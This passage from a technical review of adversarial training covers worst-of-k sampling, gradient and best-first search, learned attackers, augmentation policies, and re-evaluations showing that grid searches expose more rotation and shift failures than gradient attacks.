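These comparisons favour the penalties somewhat, because the researchers chose λ by grid accuracy on the test pictures. That probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, as the penalties also helped over a wide range of λ. Accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 pictures was slightly lower with the penalty on probabilities (between 89% and 91%) than with plain worst-of-10 (91.76%) or standard training (92.11%).

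This loss of accuracy is avoidable in theory. Yang and colleagues prove that the most robust classifier is also the most accurate on unchanged pictures, given unlimited data, a flexible enough model, and transformations that never change the correct label. On SVHN, where house numbers already appear at various angles, worst-of-10 training raised ordinary accuracy from 95.48% to about 96%, with or without the penalty on probabilities. The drop on CIFAR-10 may be due to its limited training data.

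### Why ten draws can be enough in training

Yang and colleagues trained for 80,000 steps with 64 pictures per step, or about 102 passes through the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. With ten draws per picture in each pass, the solver tries about 1,020 settings per picture over the whole of training, more than the 775 on the test grid.

If the network fails on 1% of Δ for an image, ten draws in a test will find a failure less than 10% of the time. A solver with the same chance of success on each pass would find a failure about ten times in 102 training passes.

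That calculation assumes the failing region stays in place, but the network changes with every update, so a draw made early in training gives little information about the finished network. After the last reduction in step size, three quarters of the way through training, about 26 passes remain, which give a total of 256 draws per picture. There is still a 92% chance that at least one of them lands in a region covering 1% of Δ. Training on other pictures can also help, since an update that corrects one dog at −23° may correct similar dogs.

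The number of draws isn't the only thing that matters, because training uses just the worst one. If failing settings have the highest losses, the expected number of the 102 updates that use a failing setting is:

| Share of Δ that fails | 1 draw | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| 20% | 20 | 91 | 101 |

Doubling the draws from 10 to 20 nearly doubles the number of updates on rare failures but hardly changes the number on common ones. The small measured gains could mean that most failures that training can correct are common, or that correcting a rare failure on a training picture helps little on new pictures.

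Gong and colleagues give another reason for diminishing returns. Suppose the perturbation is a small random change z with an average of zero. To first order, it changes the loss by the product of z and the gradient with respect to the picture, and this also averages zero. Ordinary augmentation therefore adds no first-order term to the average loss. The highest of k losses is different:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le k} L(x+z_i)\Big]\;\approx\;L(x)+c_k\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert$$

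The constant c_k is zero for one draw and grows with k, so worst-of-k training also penalizes a steep loss around each picture. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, c_k grows only about as fast as σ√(log k). It is about 1.54σ for 10 draws and 1.87σ for 20.

The same approach works for an angle. If the loss rises along a straight line over a range of r degrees either way, with slope s, then worst-of-k exceeds the loss in the middle by an average of

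$$rs\,\frac{k-1}{k+1}$$

If the loss is a straight line with slope s over a parameter range from −r to r, its maximum exceeds the loss at the center by rs. The highest loss among ten uniform random draws achieves 82% of that increase on average, and the highest among 20 achieves 90%. A straight line poorly describes the loss for the dog image over 60° of rotation, where a narrow peak can take many more draws to find. The calculation is more relevant after training has removed most of the sharp peaks.

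In the *MaxUp* experiments, more draws did not always improve accuracy. A ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 images with a randomly placed blank square reached 73.64% with one draw, 75.26% with four, 75.19% with ten and 74.37% with 20. A wider network did best with ten draws, at 82.48%. These accuracies were measured on unmodified images, so they don't show how the number of draws affects worst-case accuracy.

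Gong and colleagues measured robustness to pixel noise using certificates from random voting. For pixel changes with an L2 norm of at most 1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they certified 40% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 23% for ordinary training on noisy pictures and 38% for an earlier method based on PGD. This gain doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. But they tried between 5 and 150 draws and reported only the best result for each noise limit, so the figures don't show how many draws were necessary.

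### Five gradient steps

Gradient ascent was the weakest search in tests on rotations and shifts, yet Yang and colleagues found it useful in training. They started from one random setting per picture and took five steps. On CIFAR-10, this gave a grid accuracy of 69.74% without a penalty and up to 78.93% with one, which was higher than worst-of-20 with either penalty. On SVHN without a penalty, it did worse than worst-of-10 (87.29% compared with 90.35%). Testing these networks with a gradient attack instead of a grid makes them look much more robust.

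Yang and colleagues probably used tiny steps. They list step sizes of 0.03 for each shift and 0.3 for the rotation, without units, and say that they follow Engstrom and colleagues. These are exactly 1% of 3 pixels and 30°, which suggests that the units are pixels and degrees. If so, and if every step has that fixed length, five steps shift the image by at most 0.15 pixels in each direction and rotate it by at most 1.5°. The distance would be very different if the angle were in radians, because 0.3 radians is about 17°, and it would also differ if the software multiplied the step size by the raw gradient.

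With steps of 0.3°, the solver has no chance of moving from the dog's low peak at 8° to the high one at −23°. It amounts to one random draw followed by a short climb, which raises the loss by about

$$5\sum_i \alpha_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_i}\right|$$

where α_i is the step size for parameter i. This is a slope penalty much like the one in the *MaxUp* analysis, but around a random setting instead of the unchanged picture. On the side of the dog's high peak, where the loss rises by 0.5 per degree, a climb of 1.5° adds 0.75. On a flat part it adds nothing.

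Over many passes, the random starts cover the whole range, and the updates reduce the slope wherever the loss is steep. This could explain how a solver that seldom finds the perturbation with the highest loss can still produce a network with fewer high-loss perturbations. A direct test would replace the five gradient steps with a random move of the same length. If grid accuracy fell, the gain would be due to the direction of the gradient.

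Five-step training without a penalty needs six times as many passes as standard training, about the same as worst-of-10. Yang and colleagues describe the running time of five-step training as comparable to that of worst-of-20, probably because half of its passes are backward passes, which are slower than forward ones.

### The worst of several kinds of change

An attacker may be able to choose between rotating a picture and adding pixel noise. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks against both. For each picture, they used PGD to find damaging noise and worst-of-10 to find a damaging rotation and shift. One method trained on whichever had the higher loss, and another trained on both. These are the results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, with a grid search for rotations and shifts:

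| Training | Unchanged | Noise | Rotation and shift | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift only | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Both examples | 93.6% | 67.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| Worse example only | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Training on either kind alone gives almost no protection against the other. Training on the worse of the two examples comes within 5.3 points of 71.0%, the best result possible if one network could match both of the networks trained on a single kind.

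Tramèr and Boneh argue that some of this shortfall may be unavoidable. They construct an artificial task in which each input has one reliable feature and many faint ones. A classifier that relies on the reliable feature resists small noise, but a shift can hide that feature among the faint ones. A classifier that relies on the faint features resists shifts, but small noise can overwhelm those features. If real images work similarly, no inner solver can remove this conflict.

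However, they also describe a way to avoid much of the conflict on CIFAR-10. Rotations and shifts leave black areas at the edges, so a program could send pictures with black areas to one specialist network and all others to the other. This combination would average about 76.8% accuracy over the two attacks, compared with 73.0% for the better of the jointly trained networks. Adversarial training therefore failed to find an available solution, at least for an attacker who uses only one kind of change at a time.

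Training time grows in proportion to the number of kinds of perturbation. The full version of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* specifies ten PGD steps for the noise and ten draws for the rotation and shift on CIFAR-10. Training on the worse of these two perturbations then takes about 32 passes per image, 16 times as many as standard training.

Networks trained with this method also lose accuracy when the attacker can mix the two changes. Tramèr and Boneh combined smaller rotations and shifts with weaker noise, and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. If the network will face mixtures, Δ needs to include them during training.

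Gradient solvers can miss failures, as happened in an MNIST experiment with three kinds of pixel noise. For one kind, the network trained on the worst example had an accuracy of 75.7% under PGD, but 56.0% under a combination of attacks that included one that needs no gradients. Training had partly removed the gradients that PGD follows without removing the failures. Random draws don't depend on gradients, so they avoid this problem.

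### Word substitutions

The value of a better search depends on the size of Δ. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) tested this with language models by replacing up to about a tenth of the words in a text with synonyms. These replacements allow an average of about 28 versions of each sentence in SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. They allow about 10²⁵ versions of a text in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about encyclopedia paragraphs, and about 10⁶⁴ in IMDB, a set of full film reviews.

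Ivgi and Berant's search first masks each word in turn to see which ones matter most to the model's answer, then tries synonyms for those words. It keeps a list of partly changed texts and always continues from the one for which the model gives the correct answer the lowest probability. It can therefore return to an earlier text when a series of substitutions stops lowering that probability. Ivgi and Berant compared this best-first search with random sampling. Some of the methods generated their examples once, before the final training, and others generated new ones against the current model at every step.

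The table shows accuracy under two search attacks with 2,000 queries each, followed by training time as a multiple of standard training:

| Training examples | SST-2 | BoolQ | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 80.5%, 1× | 50.0%, 1× | 41.2%, 1× |
| One random version, prepared once | 83.5%, 1.9× | 52.2%, 2.1× | 50.3%, 1.5× |
| Eight random versions, prepared once | 83.3%, 5.4× | 61.3%, 9.3× | 60.9%, 8.0× |
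| Best-first search, prepared once | 84.6%, 5.4× | 62.3%, 63× | 54.3%, 60× |
| Worst of 1,000 draws at every step | 84.9%, 15× | 66.0%, 280× | 68.5%, 249× |
| Best-first search at every step | 85.3%, 21× | 68.7%, 216× | 78.9%, 271× |

With up to 1,000 queries each, best-first search beat sampling by 0.4 points on SST-2, 2.7 on BoolQ and 10.4 on IMDB, so its advantage grew with the number of possible versions. On IMDB, using the search to prepare examples only once gave worse results than using eight random versions, and took more than seven times as long. This suggests that damaging examples become much less useful once the model has changed.

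The general advantage is probably smaller than 10.4 points, because the test used the same search as the training. Under a genetic attack not used in training, the model trained with best-first search had 81.9% accuracy on IMDB, and the model trained with sampling had 79.6%. But the genetic attack was weaker, so it may have missed failures that would distinguish the two models.

These times can also be used to check cost estimates made by counting passes. Half of each batch consisted of attacked texts, so training with 1,000 draws should take about 250 times as long as standard training. It took 249 times as long on IMDB and 280 times as long on BoolQ.

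### Would a better solver help?

Engstrom and colleagues expected robustness to improve further if training found the worst case more reliably. The gains from gradient steps with a penalty and from best-first search on long texts support this.

A typical SST-2 sentence has 28 possible versions, so the 1,000 random draws used in training almost certainly included the worst one. Accuracy under attack was still only 1.4 points higher than after training with one random version, and 6.8 points below the model's accuracy on unchanged sentences. Most of the remaining failures must have another cause, such as too few training sentences or a limit of the model itself.

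Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results provide similar evidence. The two networks trained against both noise and rotations reached 100% accuracy on the training images but about 65% on test images under attack. A stronger solver might have found more failures on the training images, but much of the gap probably comes from poor generalization to new images.

The network and the length of training may matter as much as the solver. Tramèr and Boneh trained a wide network on rotations and shifts for 205 passes through the data. With plain worst-of-10, it had a grid accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 69.17% and 71.17% in the other two studies. Their grid may have differed from the grids in those studies, but the gap of at least 11 points is larger than any gain from replacing worst-of-10 with another solver on CIFAR-10.

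The next table compares each solver with one random draw in the same study, without a penalty. Gains are in percentage points of grid accuracy for images and of accuracy under attack for text. The multiples for images compare numbers of passes, which can overstate the time, while those for text compare measured times.

| Solver in training | Study and data | Multiple of standard training | Gain over one draw |
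|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-10 | Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| Worst-of-10 | Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 5.5 | 19.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 12.9 |
| One draw, with penalty | Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 15.1 |
| Worst-of-10, with penalty | Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6.5 | 19.1 |
| Worst-of-20, with penalty | Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 11.5 | 19.2 |
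| Five gradient steps | Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 11.5 |
| Five gradient steps, with penalty | Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 20.6 |
| Worst-of-1,000 | Ivgi and Berant, SST-2 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Worst-of-1,000 | Ivgi and Berant, IMDB | 249 | 18.2 |
| Best-first search | Ivgi and Berant, IMDB | 271 | 28.6 |

For a tester with little computation to spare, the penalty with a single draw gives the best result in the table relative to the computation it uses. Using ten draws instead adds about 4 points on CIFAR-10 but takes roughly three times as many passes.

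None of these experiments, all from 2019 to 2021, reports grid accuracy for image networks trained with between 20 and 775 draws per picture, and on ImageNet the only comparison is between one draw and ten. None trains on the worst of all 775 settings, although that might be practical for small MNIST networks. They also don't compare more draws with more passes through the data at equal running time. Twenty draws over 100 passes and ten draws over 200 passes try the same number of settings, but the second schedule makes twice as many updates.

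## Training experiments with learned attackers and augmentation policies

Most of the solvers described so far start a new search each time training uses an image. Amortization replaces these searches with a learned attacker, a network with weights ψ. Worst-of-10 runs the model ten times to choose a rotation, while a trained attacker needs only one forward pass, often through a much smaller network. This is only useful if the attacker's proposals stay close to the worst case as the model changes.

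### Per-input attackers and shared policies

A per-input attacker receives the picture and can propose a different angle for each one, while a shared policy uses the same angle for every picture or draws each picture's angle from the same probability distribution.

Suppose the loss on the dog picture is 3.1 at −23°, the loss on a cat picture is 2.9 at 23°, and both losses are 0.1 at the other picture's worst angle. A perfect per-input attacker turns the dog to −23° and the cat to 23°, for an average loss of 3.0. The best single angle for both is −23°, where the average is only 1.6. More training can't close this gap of 1.4, because for any set of pictures

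$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x,\delta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_{\delta} L(x,\delta)\big]$$

where L(x, δ) is the loss on picture x at setting δ. A tester who used the shared angle would report a robust accuracy of 50% when it is really zero.

A random shared policy can do better if the solver draws from it several times. With half its probability on each angle, eight draws miss a given picture's bad angle with probability 1/256. But training the policy to maximize the average loss does not reward randomness. The even mixture has an average loss of 1.55, slightly below the 1.6 for always choosing −23°.

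*TeachAugment* (Suzuki, 2022) used an attacker between these two types. Its geometric part receives the correct label and 128 random numbers, but not the picture, and returns the six numbers of an affine transformation (a combination of rotation, shift, scaling and shear). It can rotate dogs one way and cats the other, but it draws transformations for all dogs from the same distribution, even if the classifier fails on two of them at opposite angles.

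### Training the attacker

If the transformation is differentiable, the attacker can learn by backpropagation. With δ as its proposal, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\psi L=\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\psi}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L$$

and each update moves ψ a short way along this gradient. The second factor is the slope that a first-order attack follows, so the attacker has the same difficulty with rotations. If it proposes 8° for the dog, at the top of the low peak, the slope is zero and the dog gives it no reason to try −23°. Updates for other pictures may still change its proposal for the dog.

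Another problem is that the attacker hardly learns when the model is very confident. If the model gives the correct label a probability p of 0.99, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that label's score is only 0.01 in size. Suzuki had the attacker maximize log(1 − p) instead, whose slope is 0.99 in size. On CIFAR-100, this lowered a Wide-ResNet's test error from 18.7% to 17.4%. Without the change, the learned attacker did slightly worse than the baseline, which had no attacker and an error of 18.4%.

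Choices such as "rotate" or "brighten" have no slope. The usual method for these is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Let the policy pick choice j with probability p_j, and let L_j be the resulting loss. The expected loss is the sum of p_j L_j, and since ∇p_j = p_j ∇log p_j, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\psi\sum_j p_jL_j=\sum_j p_j\,L_j\,\nabla_\psi\log p_j=\mathbb{E}_{j\sim p}\big[L_j\,\nabla_\psi\log p_j\big]$$

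The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own draws, so a few draws and their losses are enough to estimate it. Nothing has to be differentiable except the policy. (Natural evolution strategies use the same identity with a normal distribution.)

These estimates are noisy. Suppose the policy chooses between "rotate", with a loss of 2, and "brighten", with a loss of 1, with equal probability. The slope of log p with respect to the score for "rotate" is 0.5 after a draw of "rotate" and −0.5 after a draw of "brighten". The estimates are therefore 1.0 and −0.5, which average to the true gradient, 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 1.5 from both losses makes both estimates exactly 0.25. The subtraction never changes the average, because the probabilities add up to one and so ∇log p_j averages to zero.

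### How much the learned policy adds

*Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained a shared policy with REINFORCE. A small recurrent network, the controller, builds each policy from five pairs of operations, choosing from 16 operations at 10 strengths, which allows about 10²² policies. At the start of each pass through the data, the controller draws eight policies. Training applies all eight to every batch and updates the model on all the results, not just the worst. After the pass, the average loss under each policy is its reward.

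The controller gets little information this way. Over 200 passes, it receives 1,600 average losses with which to search 10²² policies.

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned policy with simpler methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50:

| Training | Copies of each picture | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 1 | 23.69% |
| Standard augmentation | 8 | 22.70% |
| Random policies | 8 | 21.68% |
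| Learned policies | 8 | 20.60% |

Learning the policy accounts for only 1.08 points of the 3.09-point total gain. The rest comes from random policies, the extra copies and a different learning-rate schedule. Training took 1,280 GPU-hours, about a twelfth of the 15,160 for AutoAugment, an earlier method that trains thousands of small networks to find its policy. Because of the eight copies, that is still eight times the 160 GPU-hours of one ordinary training run. All the reported errors are on unchanged pictures, so they don't directly measure worst-case accuracy.

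Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, tested whether the learned policies were actually adversarial. They replaced the controller with an exhaustive search that, after each pass, measured the loss of every policy in a reduced set on the whole training set and used the one with the highest loss next. Exhaustive search lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, compared with a baseline that only blanks out part of each picture. Choosing policies at random raised it by 0.5 and 1.3 points.

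The exact search used the strongest settings 77% of the time, compared with less than 30% for the controller. Three operations (rotation, colour inversion and brightness) made up more than half of its choices, while the controller kept choosing all operations about equally often. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that mild settings remained common and took this as a sign that their method does not simply ruin the pictures. Blaas and colleagues took it as evidence that the controller wasn't maximizing the loss, and suggested that its success comes from randomness and a gradual rise in difficulty.

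Their reading seems the better one, although the controller's choices come from its original paper, which used a different network. But their own difficulty schedules didn't clearly beat random policies. The best schedule gained 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, against 0.8 for random policies, and did worse than them on CIFAR-100. So the source of the controller's advantage is still uncertain.

These results don't contradict the success of worst-of-10 training against rotations and shifts. Blaas and colleagues measured accuracy on unchanged pictures, and they searched for one policy that was bad on average, from options that included colour inversion.

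### Clean, corrupted and attacked pictures

Two well-known methods from 2021 combine random augmentation with a separate gradient search for each image, so neither amortizes the search. Both papers report other metrics as well as clean accuracy.

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021, a different team from the one behind GeoRobust) builds on AugMix, which passes a picture through three random chains of operations and blends the results with the original in random proportions. AugMax keeps the random chains but searches for the most damaging proportions, so δ is four numbers. The search takes up to ten gradient steps and stops as soon as the model makes a mistake.

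*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdversarialAugment, or AdA. AdA passes each picture through a trained image-to-image network, such as EDSR, which normally sharpens low-resolution pictures. For each picture, gradient ascent slightly changes that network's weights so that its output raises the classifier's loss. Here δ has one component for each of the network's weights, far more than a rotation has.

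The next table gives accuracy before and after adding the adversarial part. "Corrupted" is the average accuracy over 15 fixed kinds of damage, such as blur and fog. The attack on AugMax is the worst of 10 rotations and shifts, and the attack on AdA is pixel noise of at most 2/255 per value.

| Change in training | Unchanged | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random to learned policies, ImageNet (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.32% → 79.40% | not reported | not reported |
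| AugMix to AugMax, CIFAR-10 (Wang and colleagues) | 96.25% → 96.39% | 89.08% → 92.11% | 54.30% → 63.20% |
| No added augmentation to AdA, CIFAR-10 (Calian and colleagues) | 91.17% → 93.37% | 70.63% → 84.53% | 0.47% → 41.13% |
| AugMix to AugMix with AdA, CIFAR-10 (Calian and colleagues) | 96.09% → 96.15% | 87.74% → 90.60% | 7.17% → 35.13% |

In both comparisons with AugMix, accuracy rises a lot under attack but barely changes on unmodified pictures, so reporting only clean accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

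Some of AugMax's 8.9-point gain under rotations and shifts may come from its change to how the network normalizes its internal signals. In a test on another network, AugMax beat plain AugMix by 1.66 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, but by only 0.93 points when AugMix used the same normalization. Worst-of-10 is also a weak test, so robust accuracy is probably below 63.20%.

Training directly on the expected perturbation protects better than AugMax or AdA. The network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on one random rotation and shift per picture scored 79.92% under the worst-of-10 attack. In tests by Calian and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training against pixel noise reached 78.20%, nearly twice AdA's 41.13%. AugMax and AdA are more useful when nobody knows the perturbations in advance.

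A stronger search did not help AugMax on corrupted pictures. When Wang and colleagues let the search continue until it had found three mistakes instead of one, accuracy fell from 90.67% to 90.21%. They also built a version that adversarially chose both the proportions of the operations and their strengths, using worst-of-5 and a pixel-displacement attack for the strengths. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 56.61% on unchanged pictures and 38.65% on corrupted ones, compared with 78.52% and 64.02% for AugMax. The comparison leaves out accuracy under worst-case rotations, where the more adversarial version might have done better.

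AugMax took 5,264 seconds per pass through ImageNet on one graphics processor, compared with 2,669 for standard training, 3,622 for AugMix and 37,162 for PGD training. Searching over four numbers with early stopping is therefore fast enough that amortizing it would save little.

### Perturbations that destroy the label

An attacker that maximizes the loss without limits can black out the whole picture, and training on the result teaches the model to label a black square as, for example, a dog. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by keeping all strengths in a moderate range. AdA lets each layer's weights change by only a small fraction, typically 1.5%, and reduces the change if the output no longer resembles the original.

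Even so, a good search cannot always make up for a poor choice of Δ. With two other image-to-image networks, which blur small images, AdA reduced accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images from 91.17% to 78.30% with one and 75.18% with the other.

TeachAugment uses a second classifier, the teacher, to replace most of this tuning. The attacker maximizes

$$L\big(f_\theta(T(x;\delta)),y\big)-L\big(f_{\text{teacher}}(T(x;\delta)),y\big)$$

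Suppose a tilted image of a dog gives the model a loss of 3.1 and the teacher a loss of 0.2. The difference is 2.9, so the attacker favours this tilt. If both classifiers spread their probability evenly over ten labels for an all-black image, each has a loss of about 2.3 and the difference is zero.

The teacher may make the same mistakes as the model, and the attacker then misses them. If the teacher's loss on the tilted dog is 3.0, the difference falls to 0.1 and the attacker stops choosing that tilt, although a person would still recognize the dog. Shared mistakes seem most likely with one of Suzuki's two kinds of teacher, whose weights are a running average of the model's own. Suzuki reports better ordinary performance than earlier augmentation methods in image classification, segmentation and learning without labels, but an attacker that avoids shared mistakes would be poor at measuring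 robust accuracy.

### Collapse and cycling

The dog and cat example shows why a shared policy tends to collapse. Blaas and colleagues prove that if one policy has the highest average loss, an optimal controller must choose it every time. After collapse, training never includes the cat at 23°. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, can prevent this. Zhang and colleagues used a very small one.

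Collapse can then lead to cycling. Training at −23° lowers the dog's loss until the cat's loss is higher, and the policy then switches to 23°. While training concentrates on the cat, the model may start to fail on the dog again. Balcan and colleagues' result on alternating best responses suggests that this cycle may never end.

Suzuki addresses this with experience replay, a technique from reinforcement learning. Training stores a copy of the attacker after every ten passes through CIFAR or every pass through ImageNet, then draws from the stored copies at random, slightly favoring newer ones. The model then trains on both −23° and 23° in the same period. The drawback is that many of the proposals target an earlier version of the model.

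### The gap between a proposal and a fresh search

The amortization gap is the highest loss found by a fresh search minus the loss at the attacker's proposal. Zhang and colleagues did not measure it. Blaas and colleagues came closest, but they compared the operations chosen by the two searches, not the resulting losses. AugMax and AdA have no amortization gap because they search again for each image, though their gradient searches may miss the maximum.

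Indirect evidence suggests that the gap can be large. In the pixel-noise experiments by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, learned per-input attackers produced both the least robust model and the most robust one, depending on the structure of the attacker's network.

Measuring the gap can be quick when δ has three parameters. Testing the grid of 775 settings on 100 CIFAR-10 images takes 77,500 queries, which is less computation than one pass through the training set. A researcher could repeat the check every ten or twenty passes and, whenever the gap grows, retrain the attacker or return to worst-of-k.

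*SADA* (2018) uses a learned generator, BBGAN, to diagnose a finished model instead of training one. BBGAN proposes camera and lighting settings for a virtual scene that make the YOLOv3 object detector fail. *SADA* compares these proposals with the nearest settings in BBGAN's training data and finds that they are new, which rules out simple copying. The comparison doesn't show that BBGAN finds failures far from those it learned from. If the training data contain no failures near −23°, there is little reason to expect a proposal there.

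The researchers also arranged a scene with a toy car and desk lamps according to the generator's proposals, then photographed it with a phone. The detector gave the photograph the same wrong label as the virtual image, so a failure can carry over from simulation to reality, but one illustrated case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

### Tuning a learned attacker

A learned attacker has its own settings, such as learning rates, and a badly tuned attacker makes the model look more robust than it is. The most thorough test of this is in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), which attacked reinforcement learning agents that control simulated walking and running bodies. Such agents learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high return, the total reward over an episode. The attacker may change every number the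 agent observes by a small amount at every step, so the attack is closer to pixel noise than to changing a few fixed parameters. But the attacker has to learn a whole strategy, which makes it sensitive to tuning.

The experiments used three kinds of learned attacker. Robust SARSA learns to predict the return of each action and steers the agent towards those with low predicted returns. SA-RL directly learns how to change the agent's observations. PA-AD learns which action would do the most harm, then uses a gradient step to find a change to the observations that pushes the agent towards that action. Varying the settings and random seeds produced 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to about 200 in most earlier work.

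To test whether attack settings that work well against one defence also work well against others, Andam and colleagues trained agents with six defences and attacked each with the same 432 configurations of PA-AD. They compared the strongest 5% of configurations (about 22) against each defence and found little overlap. An attacker tuned on one defence may therefore be weak against another, making the second defence look more robust than it is.

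The choice of attacker also changed the ranking of defences. This table shows the lowest return that each kind of attacker achieved:

| Body and defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| HalfCheetah, Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Walker2d, Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

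On Walker2d, a tester who used only the SA-RL attack would conclude that PA-ATLA is more than twice as robust as Advis, but the Robust SARSA attack gives the opposite ranking. When each defence is judged by its worst result, Advis's return is about 500 higher, although returns varied by more than that between episodes.

SA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training a learned SA-RL attacker against it. New SA-RL attackers trained against the finished agent still cut its return on HalfCheetah from 5,401 to 343, so training clearly left severe failures that a new attacker of the same kind could find. The study doesn't report the return under the attacker used in training, so it doesn't measure the amortization gap.

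Advis, the study's own defence, has no learned attacker. It computes bounds on how far the allowed changes could shift the agent's choices, and from these a worst-case policy. It then reuses episodes from ordinary training, giving each a weight of

$$\rho=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{worst}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π is the agent's probability of taking action a_t in state s_t. Episodes that would be more common under attack count for more, so the weighted average estimates the return under attack. The weights can become extreme in long episodes. If each ratio is 0.8, the weight after 50 steps is about 0.00001. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of episodes and normalized weights. With similar batch sizes, Advis took 1.4 times as long as ordinary training on HalfCheetah, compared with 2.1 times for SA-ATLA and 3.9 times for PA-ATLA.

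Evaluation took far longer, with about 8,300 processor-hours needed to test six defences on one body, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker. The researchers therefore checked whether random tuning could replace the full grid. They attacked the PA-ATLA agents with Robust SARSA, using 7, 14, 28 or 56 random configurations instead of the grid's 144. No random search found a stronger attack than the grid did, though the larger ones came close.

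This doesn't show that a grid is better for the same number of attackers, since even the largest random search used well under half as many as the grid. As a rough guide, if 5% of configurations are strong enough to expose an agent's weakness, 7 random ones will include at least one of them 30% of the time, and 56 will 94% of the time. The tuning has to start again for every defence, because the strong configurations differ between defences.

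## Re-evaluations that find weaker robustness than first reported

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much a test can miss when it repeats the search used in training. They trained networks on rotations and shifts, using five gradient steps per picture to search for the worst case, then tested them with the same gradient method and with the grid of 775 settings.

### The same networks under two tests

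The last column gives the grid accuracy of networks with standard training, for comparison:

| Data | Unchanged | Gradient attack | Grid | Grid, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.06% | 95.46% | 87.29% | 18.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% | 9.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.87% | 65.56% | 37.87% | 5.09% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack lowers accuracy by 2.0 points and the grid lowers it by 22.1. A tester who used only the gradient attack would therefore report a robust accuracy at least 20 points too high. On all three datasets, the gradient attack finds about a tenth as many failures as the grid.

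The training still raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 9.52% to 69.74%, compared with 58.29% for training on one random draw per picture. A defence can therefore be useful even if its reported robustness was badly overstated. To judge the method, a re-evaluation has to run the same strong search on a baseline network too.

The networks also ranked in the wrong order under the gradient attack. Yang and colleagues trained two other versions on CIFAR-10, one on both unchanged and attacked pictures and one with an added penalty for inconsistent scores. Under the gradient attack, the version with the penalty had the lowest accuracy of the three, at 88.15%. On the grid it had the highest, at 77.72%, compared with 69.74% and 64.26% for the others.

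### Why the test misses failures

A test can overstate robustness for several reasons, each with different symptoms:

| Cause | What a tester would see |
|---|---|
| Training and testing both miss the same part of Δ | Repeating the usual search changes nothing, but a few random draws find failures |
| Training has flattened the loss where the solver starts | Slopes at the starting points are close to zero, but failures remain farther away |
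| The search has too few queries to find rare failures | Accuracy keeps falling as the same solver gets more queries |
| Non-differentiable steps give misleading gradients | The computed slope disagrees with the change in loss between nearby settings |

Misleading gradients probably don't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Yang and colleagues used a differentiable version of the rotation. It is also unlikely that training always missed the same part of the range, since its searches started from random settings and so covered the whole range over time.

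Too few starting points could explain most of the gap. The attack found about 2 of the 22 percentage points of failures. One random draw per picture would find as many if the vulnerable pictures failed on an average of 9% of the perturbations in Δ, so the result is consistent with the gradient steps adding nothing to the random start.

The comparison can't show whether training flattened the loss, but flattening probably explains only a small part of the gap. Gradient ascent did almost as badly on a CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained on random rotations and shifts, without using gradient steps to choose them. It found 4.1 of the 31.1 percentage points of failures on that network, or 13%, compared with 9% here. The networks differ, and the number of steps may too.

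A tester could separate these causes by running the attack from ten random settings and recording the loss at those settings before any gradient steps. If accuracy is about the same with and without the steps, the gradient steps aren't strengthening the attack. Measuring the slope of the loss at random settings, on networks trained with and without gradient steps, would show whether training had flattened the loss.

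In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, the MNIST network trained on worst-of-10 examples has a gap of nearly 10 points between its worst-of-10 and grid accuracy. The small budget of ten random draws almost certainly explains this gap. Random draws use no gradients and don't consistently miss the same perturbations, so most of the gap must come from failures too rare for ten draws to find.

### Networks designed to handle rotation

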